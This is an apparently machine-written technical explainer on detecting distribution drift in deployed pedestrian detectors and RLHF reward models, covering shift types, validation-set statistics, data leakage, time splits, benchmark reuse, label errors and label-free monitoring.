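# Detecting distribution drift in deployed perception and reward models

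## What drifts in deployed models, and the three checks against it

Distribution drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed machine-learning model receives. The developer trains the model on past examples and then freezes its parameters, so its error rate can rise when the inputs change, for example when winter comes or a supplier replaces a camera. Shift is the broader term for any difference between training data and deployment data, including one that existed on the first day because the developer sampled badly.

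Drift matters for perception models, which turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings, and for reward models, which developers train on human judgements to score outputs as people would. Although the two have little in common technically, both stand in for judgements that people could make, but not quickly or often enough. Developers use the same three checks for both. They test the model on held-out labelled data, monitor the live data for drift, and periodically retrain the model on new labels.

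### A pedestrian detector and a reward model

A camera behind a car's windscreen sends each image to a neural network, which returns a set of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Further software keeps the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold and discards the rest, so a lower threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on camera detectors in rain, fog, glare and low light, notes that a miss can cause a collision, while a false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown. A miss also leaves no trace at run time, because the log looks the same as it would for an empty street, whereas a false alarm produces a box that an engineer can inspect afterwards.

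Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to add a small linear layer to a language model. The model reads a prompt and an answer, and the layer converts the model's final internal state into a single number, the answer's score. Because this number has no natural unit, annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt instead of supplying target scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the resulting dataset as a list of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

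The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $a$ to item $b$ at $p_a/(p_a+p_b)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$, gives, for two answers $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $q$,

$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{e^{r(q,a)}+e^{r(q,b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(q,a)-r(q,b))}}.$$

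Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the annotator's choice. This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and about 3.05 when the answer the annotator rejected leads by 3.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The constant could even vary from prompt to prompt, because each comparison concerns one prompt. A score of 4 therefore means little by itself, and a rising average score over a month doesn't show that answers have improved, since users may have sent different prompts.

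The labels should also be treated with some caution. Annotators work under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to use. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit the reward model to them. In the last step they sample fresh answers from the language model, now called the policy, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective is

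$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(q,a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model from which it started. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the policy gives an answer and the probability that the starting model gives it. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and under strong enough optimisation the score can go on rising while true quality falls, a failure known as overoptimisation.

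InstructGPT, which Lambert treats as the canonical recipe for the period around ChatGPT's release, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Leading models now go through many rounds of training. A reward model is thus "deployed" largely inside its developer's own training runs, and its live data are the current policy's outputs.

### Three kinds of shift

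Let $x$ stand for what the model receives and $y$ for the right answer. For the detector, $x$ is an image and $y$, in the simplest version, is whether a pedestrian is in it. For the reward model, $x$ is a prompt with two answers and $y$ is the one that a person prefers. The joint probability of inputs and right answers factorises in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

Here $P(x)$ describes which inputs occur and how often, and $P(y \mid x)$ describes the right answer for a given input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students have learned, derives the standard categories of drift from these two factors.

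Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ with $P(y \mid x)$ constant. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Label shift is a change in $P(y)$ with $P(x \mid y)$ constant. For example, pedestrians become more common near a stadium on match days but look the same as before. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$ with $P(x)$ constant, as when people shown the same two answers come to prefer the one they used to reject.

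Researchers can produce these changes deliberately. For covariate drift, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) blurs an image, adds noise or alters its colours, but keeps the label. For concept drift, it keeps the image and permutes the class names, so the same image gets a different label. For gradual drift, it switches each label to its new value with a probability $\alpha_t$ that follows a schedule, so old and new labels coexist for a while.

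Label shift can change $P(y \mid x)$, as concept drift does, but under label shift each class goes on producing the same inputs. Suppose that a pedestrian produces a certain blurred upright shape three times as often as a background object does. If one candidate region in a hundred holds a pedestrian, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 3 per cent that the shape is a pedestrian. If one region in ten does, the probability is 25 per cent. The definition of "pedestrian" is the same in both cases, but the right degree of confidence for an ambiguous input is different, and so is the threshold that suits it.

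Sources name these shifts inconsistently, so the formula identifies a shift more reliably than the name. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists prior probability shift, target shift and global drift as other names for label shift. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning systems, uses "concept drift" for significant changes in the distributions of a model's input features, which is covariate shift under the definitions above. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues tried to standardize the terms in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012) and found one earlier paper that defined covariate shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the reverse of common usage.

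They also list cases in which both factors change at once, which they thought rarer than the others and, in 2012, impossible to solve.

These categories don't measure how much damage a change does. A city could repaint all its buses, which would change $P(x)$ without making pedestrian detection worse. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error above a level the developer set beforehand. The developer has to choose that level based on the application, because it can't be derived from the data.

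### Where fog, cameras, users and policies belong

Fog and low sun cause covariate shift as long as the pedestrian remains visible, because the images look different but the right answer for each stays the same. Changes to the camera do too, even though the streets have not changed. A new lens or sensor alters the colour, sharpness and noise of every image, and dirt on the lens hides part of it. These shifts differ more in their timing. Low sun returns in the same weeks each year, fog can come and go within an hour, and a new camera arrives on one production date and stays. Dirt builds up on a single car until someone washes it, so it may hardly affect a fleet-wide average.

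Concept drift occurs when, for example, users come to prefer shorter answers. The prompts and answers can stay the same, but users now choose the short answer in pairs where they used to choose the long one. Label shift has almost no meaning for a reward model that learns from pairs, because if developers present the two answers in random order, the first one is the right choice half the time regardless of what people prefer.

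When training changes a policy's style, the reward model faces covariate shift. The policy's answers may have become longer, or acquired headings and a warmer tone, while people's standards stay the same. Unlike fog, which occurs regardless of where a detector is weak, this shift depends on the model it affects. Optimisation moves the answers towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores too highly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a similar effect in spam filtering, where an adversary works around the existing classifier and so changes the data it receives, although a policy has no such intent.

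The classification becomes doubtful when the fog is thick enough to hide the pedestrian and the image is a nearly uniform grey. An annotator who has only the image will draw no box, but one who also has the laser scanner's data, or a clearer frame from two seconds later, will draw one. Both labels are defensible, because the first records what the image shows and the second records what is in the road. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label as a draw from a probability distribution at each input, whereas older theory assumed one fixed label per input. In that notation, a grey image has some probability of being labelled "pedestrian", and that probability depends on where the car is. If the grey images in the training data came mostly from empty motorways and the new ones come from town crossings, then $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ have both changed, even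 though the definition of a pedestrian has not. New labels cannot fully fix this because they don't restore the information missing from the image, so the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

The type of shift also depends on whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input, which can be ambiguous. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate problems in which the input determines the answer, such as detecting card fraud from a user's behaviour, from problems in which the answer produces the input, such as diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. They allow covariate shift only in the first kind and label shift only in the second, where they count a change in $P(x \mid y)$ as concept shift. A pedestrian in the road produces the pixels, so by this rule fog would be a concept shift for the detector. If $y$ is instead the box that an annotator draws after looking at the image,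 fog is a covariate shift. Most work on perception follows the second reading, usually without comment. There is little ambiguity for reward models, since people read the responses before they choose.

Even with the causal question settled, the same change can be both covariate shift and label shift. This happens, for example, if every image is unambiguous and the only change is that more of them contain pedestrians. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes the overlap by adding a condition to the definition of covariate shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) adds that it can be impossible to know beforehand which of the two shifts has occurred, though estimates made under the two assumptions tend to differ noticeably. It recommends label shift methods where the class causes the features.

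### The cycle of checks

The three checks are parts of one cycle, which begins with sampling, when someone decides which camera frames or conversations to label. A random sample reflects what is common, so developers who care about fog at night usually have to search for examples of it. Annotators then draw boxes around pedestrians or compare pairs of answers.

Developers divide the labelled data before they train anything. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, then use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and to set quantities such as the detection threshold. They keep the test set back for a final estimate, because a set that has guided many choices overstates how well the chosen version performs. For deployed systems, "validation set" is also commonly used more broadly for any labelled data that developers keep out of training and use to measure a model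 before release or at intervals. Successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so putting alternate frames into training and validation would amount to measuring the model on its own training data. Assigning each drive to a single set avoids this.

A model can do badly in a rare condition and still have a good average, so developers also measure results by slice, the part of the validation set that shares a condition. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a dataset that could be sliced this way. It was recorded with five cameras on four kinds of route (campus, highway, residential and rural), each in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. An extra well-lit campus condition brings the total to 25 scenarios. For a reward model, the slices might be topics, languages or answer lengths.

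Google Cloud recommends comparing a new model with the one in production, overall and on separate segments of the data, before promoting it. Engineers then test the newly released model on live traffic, using a canary deployment, in which it serves a small share of requests at first, or an A/B test, in which it runs beside the old model so that they can compare the two.

After release, engineers can monitor a model's inputs by comparing a recent window of data with a reference window, often the training data, using statistics such as image brightness or answer length. They can also track the model's outputs, such as how many pedestrians a detector reports per hour. Neither method needs labels, but both give only indirect evidence of harm because they don't measure error. Monitoring the error rate gives direct evidence, but engineers have to wait for annotators to label the data or for a later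 event to reveal the right answer. In each case, they set a threshold for deciding that the data or the error rate has changed, and crossing it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold triggers alarms sooner but also produces more false ones.

Retraining can run at fixed intervals or start when monitoring raises an alarm because performance has dropped or the input distribution has moved. For scheduled retraining, Google Cloud mentions daily, weekly and monthly runs, with a frequency that depends on how fast the data change and how expensive retraining is. It also lists retraining on demand and whenever new training data become available. A team may fine-tune the old model on recent data or train a new one from scratch (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025, *When to retrain a machine learning model*).

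To decide how often to retrain a model, *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the performance lost by keeping a model trained on old data against the resources each retraining uses. Regol and colleagues also count the pay of the people who collect and clean the data and deploy the model, and the higher risk that generally comes with deploying a new one. Retraining on a schedule spends money even when nothing has changed, while retraining only after an alarm depends on the monitor to detect the change.

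Developers test the retrained model on the held-out data again before release. They also need to update those data, because a validation set from before the change can only test whether the new model still works under the old conditions. Reward models add a stage to the cycle, because an improved reward model does not help users until developers apply it, most often by training a policy against it. That training produces new answers, which may again be unlike any that the annotators compared.

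## What a held-out validation set can show

A score on a validation set estimates how often a model is wrong on data from the same source as the set, at the time when developers collected it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, distinguish the error over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and right answers, which nobody can compute, from the error on a finite sample $S$ of $n$ labelled examples:

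$$L_{\mathcal{D}} = P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x)\neq y\big), \qquad L_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

$L_S$ is a fair estimate of $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ if $S$ is a random sample from $\mathcal{D}$ and the developers chose the model $f$ without consulting $S$, but it doesn't estimate the error under a later distribution. A frozen model gets the same score on the same images in January and in June, even if road conditions have changed. A fixed set therefore can't reveal drift unless developers add newer data or already know how the mix of conditions has changed. The same holds for a reward model, where an error is a held-out pair in which the rejected answer gets the higher score.

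### Sampling error and slices

Count each image as 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't. If the true miss rate is $p$, this number has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The average over $n$ independent images then has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and about 95 per cent of the time the measured rate lies within

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true one. Halving this interval takes four times as many images.

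Suppose a validation set has 10,000 images, each with one pedestrian. In 9,900 of them the weather is clear, and the detector misses 5 per cent of the pedestrians, or 495. The other 100 are foggy, and it misses 10 per cent, or 10. The overall miss rate is 5.05 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.4 points. A year later the developers collect a second set with the same mix. The miss rate is unchanged in clear weather but has doubled to 20 per cent in fog. The overall rate rises only 0.1 point, to 5.15 per cent, which is well inside the interval, so someone who looked only at the overall score would not notice the change in fog.

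The fog slice shows the change better, but still unreliably. With 100 images, its interval is about ±6 points before the doubling and ±8 points after. The difference between the two samples has a standard error of 5 points, so a real doubling would be statistically significant only about half the time.

Developers can improve this cheaply when they choose which images to label. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images showed fog, the fog interval would shrink to ±1.9 points, while the one for clear weather would hardly change. The plain average over such a set no longer matches the road, so developers weight the miss rate $p_s$ of each slice by that slice's share of real driving, $w_s$:

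$$p = \sum_s w_s\, p_s.$$

This formula can also be used with an old validation set to predict the effect of a change in how often each condition occurs, which is one kind of covariate shift. If fog goes from 1 to 10 per cent of driving in November, the overall miss rate in the example rises from 5.05 to 5.5 per cent, provided that the rate within each condition stays the same. The formula can't account for a condition that is absent from the set, because there is no $p_s$ for it.

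Slicing finely has a price too. With 25 slices, about one measured rate will fall outside its 95 per cent interval by chance.

The interval assumes that the images are independent, but frames from the same drive are correlated. Suppose the 100 fog images come from five drives of 20 frames each, and the outcomes of two frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.2. The variance then grows by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$. The 100 images give about the same precision as 21 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±13 points. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026), a study of driving benchmarks, accounts for this correlation by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes to compute its intervals.

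If the detector misses nobody, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is plainly too optimistic. The chance of seeing no miss in $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and so, for small $p$,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model misses nothing in n independent validation images, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A perfect result on 100 fog images is therefore still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3 per cent. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 at the same confidence level, developers would need about 300,000 independent images without a miss.

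### Near-copies of the training data

A larger validation set doesn't help if it is the wrong kind of sample. In driving, the usual cause is a random split of video frames, which can put nearly identical frames in both the training and validation sets. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) also describes this problem. Validation sets can contain exact copies of training images too. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found that 93 per cent of the 60,317 official validation images in one mapping challenge were also in its training data. Some published models reproduced the mistakes in the training annotations.

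A model can remember places as well as images, so removing duplicate images isn't enough. Poh and colleagues examined NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. In its original split, 89.6 per cent of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They split the data again by region, which cut that share to 0.2 per cent, and trained the same models on each split. They then compared the models on 7,941 scenes that neither split had used for training, though the models trained on the original split had often seen the same places on other drives.

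The three planners that use cameras or laser scanners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when tested in places absent from their training data. A baseline without sensors lost 1.5 points, which gives a rough idea of the effect of changing the training data alone. For the planner with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the original split also drew roads that were outside every camera's view at that moment.

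When Poh and colleagues tested each model on its own division's test set, one planner scored 80.7 on the original and 80.4 on the new one. On identical scenes, it lost 3.8 points. The two test sets contained different mixtures of cities, which masked most of the loss.

*Driving on Memory* (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion. It removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in one planner's score on a benchmark that partly uses re-rendered scenes away from the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the exclusion with two other planners on recorded scenes, and these lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. Both results can be right, since a re-rendered view may contain less that a model can recognise, but Poh and colleagues leave that question open. Their experiment is the relevant one for a validation set made of recorded drives.

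Planning scores are only indirect evidence about perception, but the same paper includes a model with separate detection and mapping outputs. The paper used the geographical split that *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) proposed for nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Mean average precision, a 0-to-1 measure of detection quality, fell from 0.418 to 0.328, and the corresponding mapping score fell by 59 per cent. Each version had its own test set here, so harder scenes may explain part of the fall.

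A split by vehicle keeps every image from certain cars out of training, which tests whether the model works with a different camera or mounting. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) ran a comparable test on other sensor data, with 112 model configurations. Median precision, averaged over the classes, was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on unseen devices and 0.532 on unseen people. The random split didn't help in choosing a model either, because among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on it, those with higher scores tended to do worse on unseen devices and people.

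That last finding doesn't always hold, since the four models in the NAVSIM experiment ranked in the same order under both splits. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) likewise notes that leakage may make the performance figure unreliable without changing which model is chosen. Its example of careful splitting is Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which each city belongs to only one split. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeats advice to separate sets by both place and time. The right split depends on what the developers want to know. Holding out random drives is adequate for estimating performance on the same roads in the same months, but not in a new city or the next winter.

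### Testing on a later period

A time split uses data from before a certain date for training and later data for testing. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) used time splits for six tasks and compared each model's score on held-out examples from the training years with its score on later examples.

| Task | Training years, held out | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in US school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 |
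| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a scientific paper | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases and is 50 for guessing. All six scores fell, but Yao and colleagues chose the datasets for their large drops, so the table can't show how common such drops are. Performance didn't always worsen over time. Models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. None of the training methods the researchers tried, including some designed for shifting data, was consistently better than ordinary training.

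*Wild-Time* mainly used a single cut date for each task, with a moving cut date as its second protocol. Newer studies put more emphasis on repeating the cut at different dates, because a single date can be unrepresentative. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all the data up to each of a series of dates and tested every model on every period. On the same collection of portraits, the better convolutional networks (the usual design for images) scored about 92.8 per cent on held-out data from the training period and lost nearly 14 points on later years. A small network with no built-in assumptions about images started at 69.3 per cent and lost only 7.1 points.

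Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust after deployment. Their convolutional networks had higher held-out scores than the small network and lost more accuracy, but they still averaged about 79 per cent on later years, against 62 for the small network. A developer who had chosen by held-out score would have picked the more accurate model but greatly overestimated its later accuracy. The models' accuracies converged and their order changed only at the longest gaps. On scientific papers, where all the models used the same pretrained text representation, the model families trained on it lost a similar 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUC.

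Validation can also separate the effect of near-copies of training records from the effect of drift, since a random split hides both. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested an attack detector on shuffled records, then on whole blocks of time, which removes the neighbours of training records, and finally on a later period only. Macro F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96 on shuffled records and 0.80 on the last quarter of the data. It was 0.88 ± 0.06 across eight different cut dates, so the single cut was pessimistic.

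The advantage of a random split varies a good deal. In *Aeolus* (2025), a dataset of flight delays, random splitting raised AUC by 0.057 on average. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of click prediction, found a gain of about 0.014 at one cut date and almost none at another. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) reports that the inflation depends on the dataset when models predict how content spreads through a network. These results are a good reason to test at several dates, but none of the studies tested a pedestrian detector, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly one loses accuracy.

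### Reuse and the rebuilt ImageNet

A developer who picks the best of many versions of a model using one validation set selects partly for luck. Suppose 20 versions each have a true miss rate of 5.05 per cent on the invented set above and make mistakes independently. The best will appear to miss about 4.6 per cent. On the 100 fog images, where the true rate is 10 per cent, the best of the 20 will appear to miss about 5 per cent. Real versions of a model share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

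By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built a new test set to find out whether this had inflated the scores. They collected candidate images from a similar period on Flickr, the original source, and paid annotators to check them under nearly the original instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the final set of 10,000 images than on the old set. The best model on the old set fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. A smaller replacement for CIFAR-10, another image dataset, gave drops of 3 to 15 points.

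To find the cause, they split the difference between the old error $L_S$ and the new error $L_{S'}$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of reuse, the second is the difference between the two distributions, and the third is the sampling error of the new set. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about ±1 point, far too little to explain the drop. Each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 to 1.7. If reuse had caused the drop, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old, because they had been tuned the most. The models also kept nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they couldn't rule out that every model's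 old score was inflated by the same amount.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the new images might be harder. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that an image showed its class. This measure was noisy because each image had only about ten annotators. The Flickr candidates were probably worse on average than the images already in ImageNet, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr candidate. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 annotators, the average frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old set and 80.7 per cent for the new. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so much of the apparent failure to generalise came from how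 the replacement images were picked.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary reuse does little harm. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) summarises a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, where organisers had fresh test data from the same distribution, and reports little sign of substantial overfitting. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly with 36,000 trained models. In each run they trained 30 versions with randomly chosen settings, then picked the best on a validation set and the best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1 to 1.6 points on a language task with about 4,000 examples in total. The ranking of model types hardly changed. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the two picks were equally good on the test set, nearly always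 because they were the same model.

Fregonara and colleagues obtained these reassuring figures by trying settings at random and studying one search at a time. A team that looks at each result before designing the next version can fit the validation set more closely, so the figures may not apply to it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers software agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that pass a benchmark. As a remedy, it proposes revealing only whether a change passed and dividing a fixed allowance for error among all the possible sequences of decisions.

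The number of criteria scored also affects how large the test set must be. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that, with a fixed number of criteria, the necessary size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows, even slowly, the necessary size can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions can require a test set ten times as large. Developers who tune against dozens of small slices probably have more reason to worry than those who watch one average.

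### Wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong, on average. It used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and people to check them. The relative ranking of models survived when it removed or corrected the errors, but absolute scores are another matter. In a task with two answers, suppose that the model is wrong at a rate $e$ and the labels, independently, at a rate $\eta$. The measured error is then

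$$e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta = e + \eta - 2e\eta.$$

If a model's true error is 5 per cent and 3.3 per cent of the validation labels are wrong, the measured error is about 8 per cent. Collecting more labels of the same quality would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

In pedestrian detection, labeling errors can also make the measured miss rate too low. If the annotator and the detector both overlook a dark figure at the edge of the road, the miss isn't counted because the figure has no labeled box. Fog and darkness make this more likely. A second annotator helps only if they notice figures the first one overlooked, so a laser scan or a clearer frame is a better check.

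### A fixed set beside a fresh one

Regularly replacing the validation set can remedy both ageing and reuse. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends holding several test sets in reserve and demoting each one to a validation set after a round of use. A rolling set can reflect the current mix of weather and cameras for a perception model, or the current policy's answers for a reward model.

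It costs labels. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for testing $T$ models in succession so that, with probability $1-\delta$, every measured error is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. With a fresh set at each step, the total number of labels is

$$\frac{T\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the error rates of 12 monthly releases to within 1 point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 370,000 examples if each release has its own validation set. One shared set would need only about 31,000, but the guarantee fails if the developers use one month's result to design the next model. Both figures are conservative because the formula assumes nothing about the error rate.

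The other drawback of updating the validation set is that scores from different editions are no longer comparable. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from one pool of Flickr images, all with correct labels, and varied only how strongly annotators had to agree on an image for it to be included. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest set and the hardest. If a detector scores 3 points lower on the June edition than on the January one, the roads may have changed, or the selection process may have favored harder images.

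Keeping a fixed validation set alongside a fresh one helps separate changes in the model from changes in the data. Developers can use the fixed set to compare versions of a model under unchanged conditions, such as a retrained model and its predecessor. They can also use it to catch software faults, because if a frozen model's score on it moves, something in the processing has changed. The fresh set estimates the present error. Developers should run both the old and new models on it, so that a difference between their scores can't come from one model being tested on a harder set.

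Researchers can check the labelling by mixing old images in with the new ones and seeing whether annotators still treat them the same way. Recht and colleagues did this with at least six original ImageNet images in every annotation task. Engstrom's result shows the limits of matching new images to old ones by annotators' votes when only a few people judge each image, because images that happened to get favourable votes will look better than they are.

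Even a regularly refreshed validation set is slow to show a change in performance under a rare condition. If annotators label 100 new fog images a month, a monthly estimate of a 10 per cent miss rate has a margin of error of about ±6 points. Pooling six months of images narrows this to ±2.4 points, but if a camera fault began last month, the pooled figure would average its effect with five months of normal operation.

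## What can be detected without labels, and with few of them

A monitor that needs no labels can use every image a deployed detector processes and raise an alarm within hours, but it gives only indirect evidence of harm. If the correct labels change but the distribution of images does not, it detects nothing.

### Why pure concept drift is invisible

A monitor without labels can't detect a change in the right answers if the model is frozen and the inputs keep the same joint distribution, meaning that the same kinds of image or prompt keep arriving equally often and in the same patterns. Such a monitor receives only the inputs and what the model computes from them, such as scores, confidence values or internal activations. Because a frozen model's outputs depend only on its inputs, their distribution stays the same too, as does that of any statistic calculated from inputs and outputs together.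 If the monitor had a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm before the change, it has the same chance afterwards. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a distribution that hasn't changed.

The error rate can change by any amount even when the inputs and the model's outputs stay the same. In a task with two possible answers, a model that was wrong on 5 per cent of inputs becomes wrong on 95 per cent if every right answer is reversed. In a milder case, a reward model's users come to prefer shorter answers. The model's scores don't change, so only new comparisons can reveal the drift.

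Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a version of this result that also covers small changes in the inputs. The chance of an alarm can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new input streams, which is the largest difference between the probabilities their distributions give to the same event. Sanderink also tested this on CIFAR-10 images, pooling a model's own predictions of its errors over 10,000 images at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the pooled score reached 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. The second score follows from the set-up, so it illustrates the proof more than it adds evidence.

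The paper's main data, past prices of at most 100 US shares, are less artificial. The pooled predictions scored about 0.55 at separating a ranking model's bad days from its good ones on these data, compared with 0.72 for an index built from realised outcomes.

When the right answers change, the inputs probably seldom stay exactly the same. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that label-free detectors of concept drift rely on the two often changing together. For example, users who want shorter answers may start asking for them, and a monitor could detect the new wording in the prompts. But that wouldn't show whether the reward model now ranks answers worse.

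### Assumptions that make inference possible

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, we can't calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data unless we assume enough about the shift to leave only one possible $P(y \mid x)$ for that data. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions.

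Under covariate shift, developers can reweight the errors on the old validation set, provided that every kind of new input also occurs in the old data:

$$\text{new error} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]\right].$$

Weighting slices by their share of real driving is a special case, in which the ratio is constant within each condition. Like slice weighting, the method can't cover conditions absent from the validation set, such as thicker fog. It also becomes imprecise when conditions that are rare in the validation set are common in driving. If 100 of 10,000 validation images show fog, and fog now makes up 30 per cent of driving, each foggy image has a weight of 30 and each clear one about 0.7. The 10,000 images then have an effective sample size, usually calculated as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, of only about 1,050.

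Label shift calls for a different calculation. Suppose that a detector examines candidate regions of an image and reports a pedestrian wherever it finds a certain upright shape. In the validation set, 10 per cent of regions hold a pedestrian. The shape appears in 60 per cent of those and in 20 per cent of the others, so the detector reports 24 per cent of all regions and misses 40 pedestrians per thousand regions. In November it reports 32 per cent. If pedestrians and background still look as they did, the new share of pedestrians, $\pi$, satisfies

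$$0.6\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi) = 0.32,$$

which gives $\pi = 0.3$. Pedestrians have become three times as common, and the misses have tripled to 120 per thousand regions.

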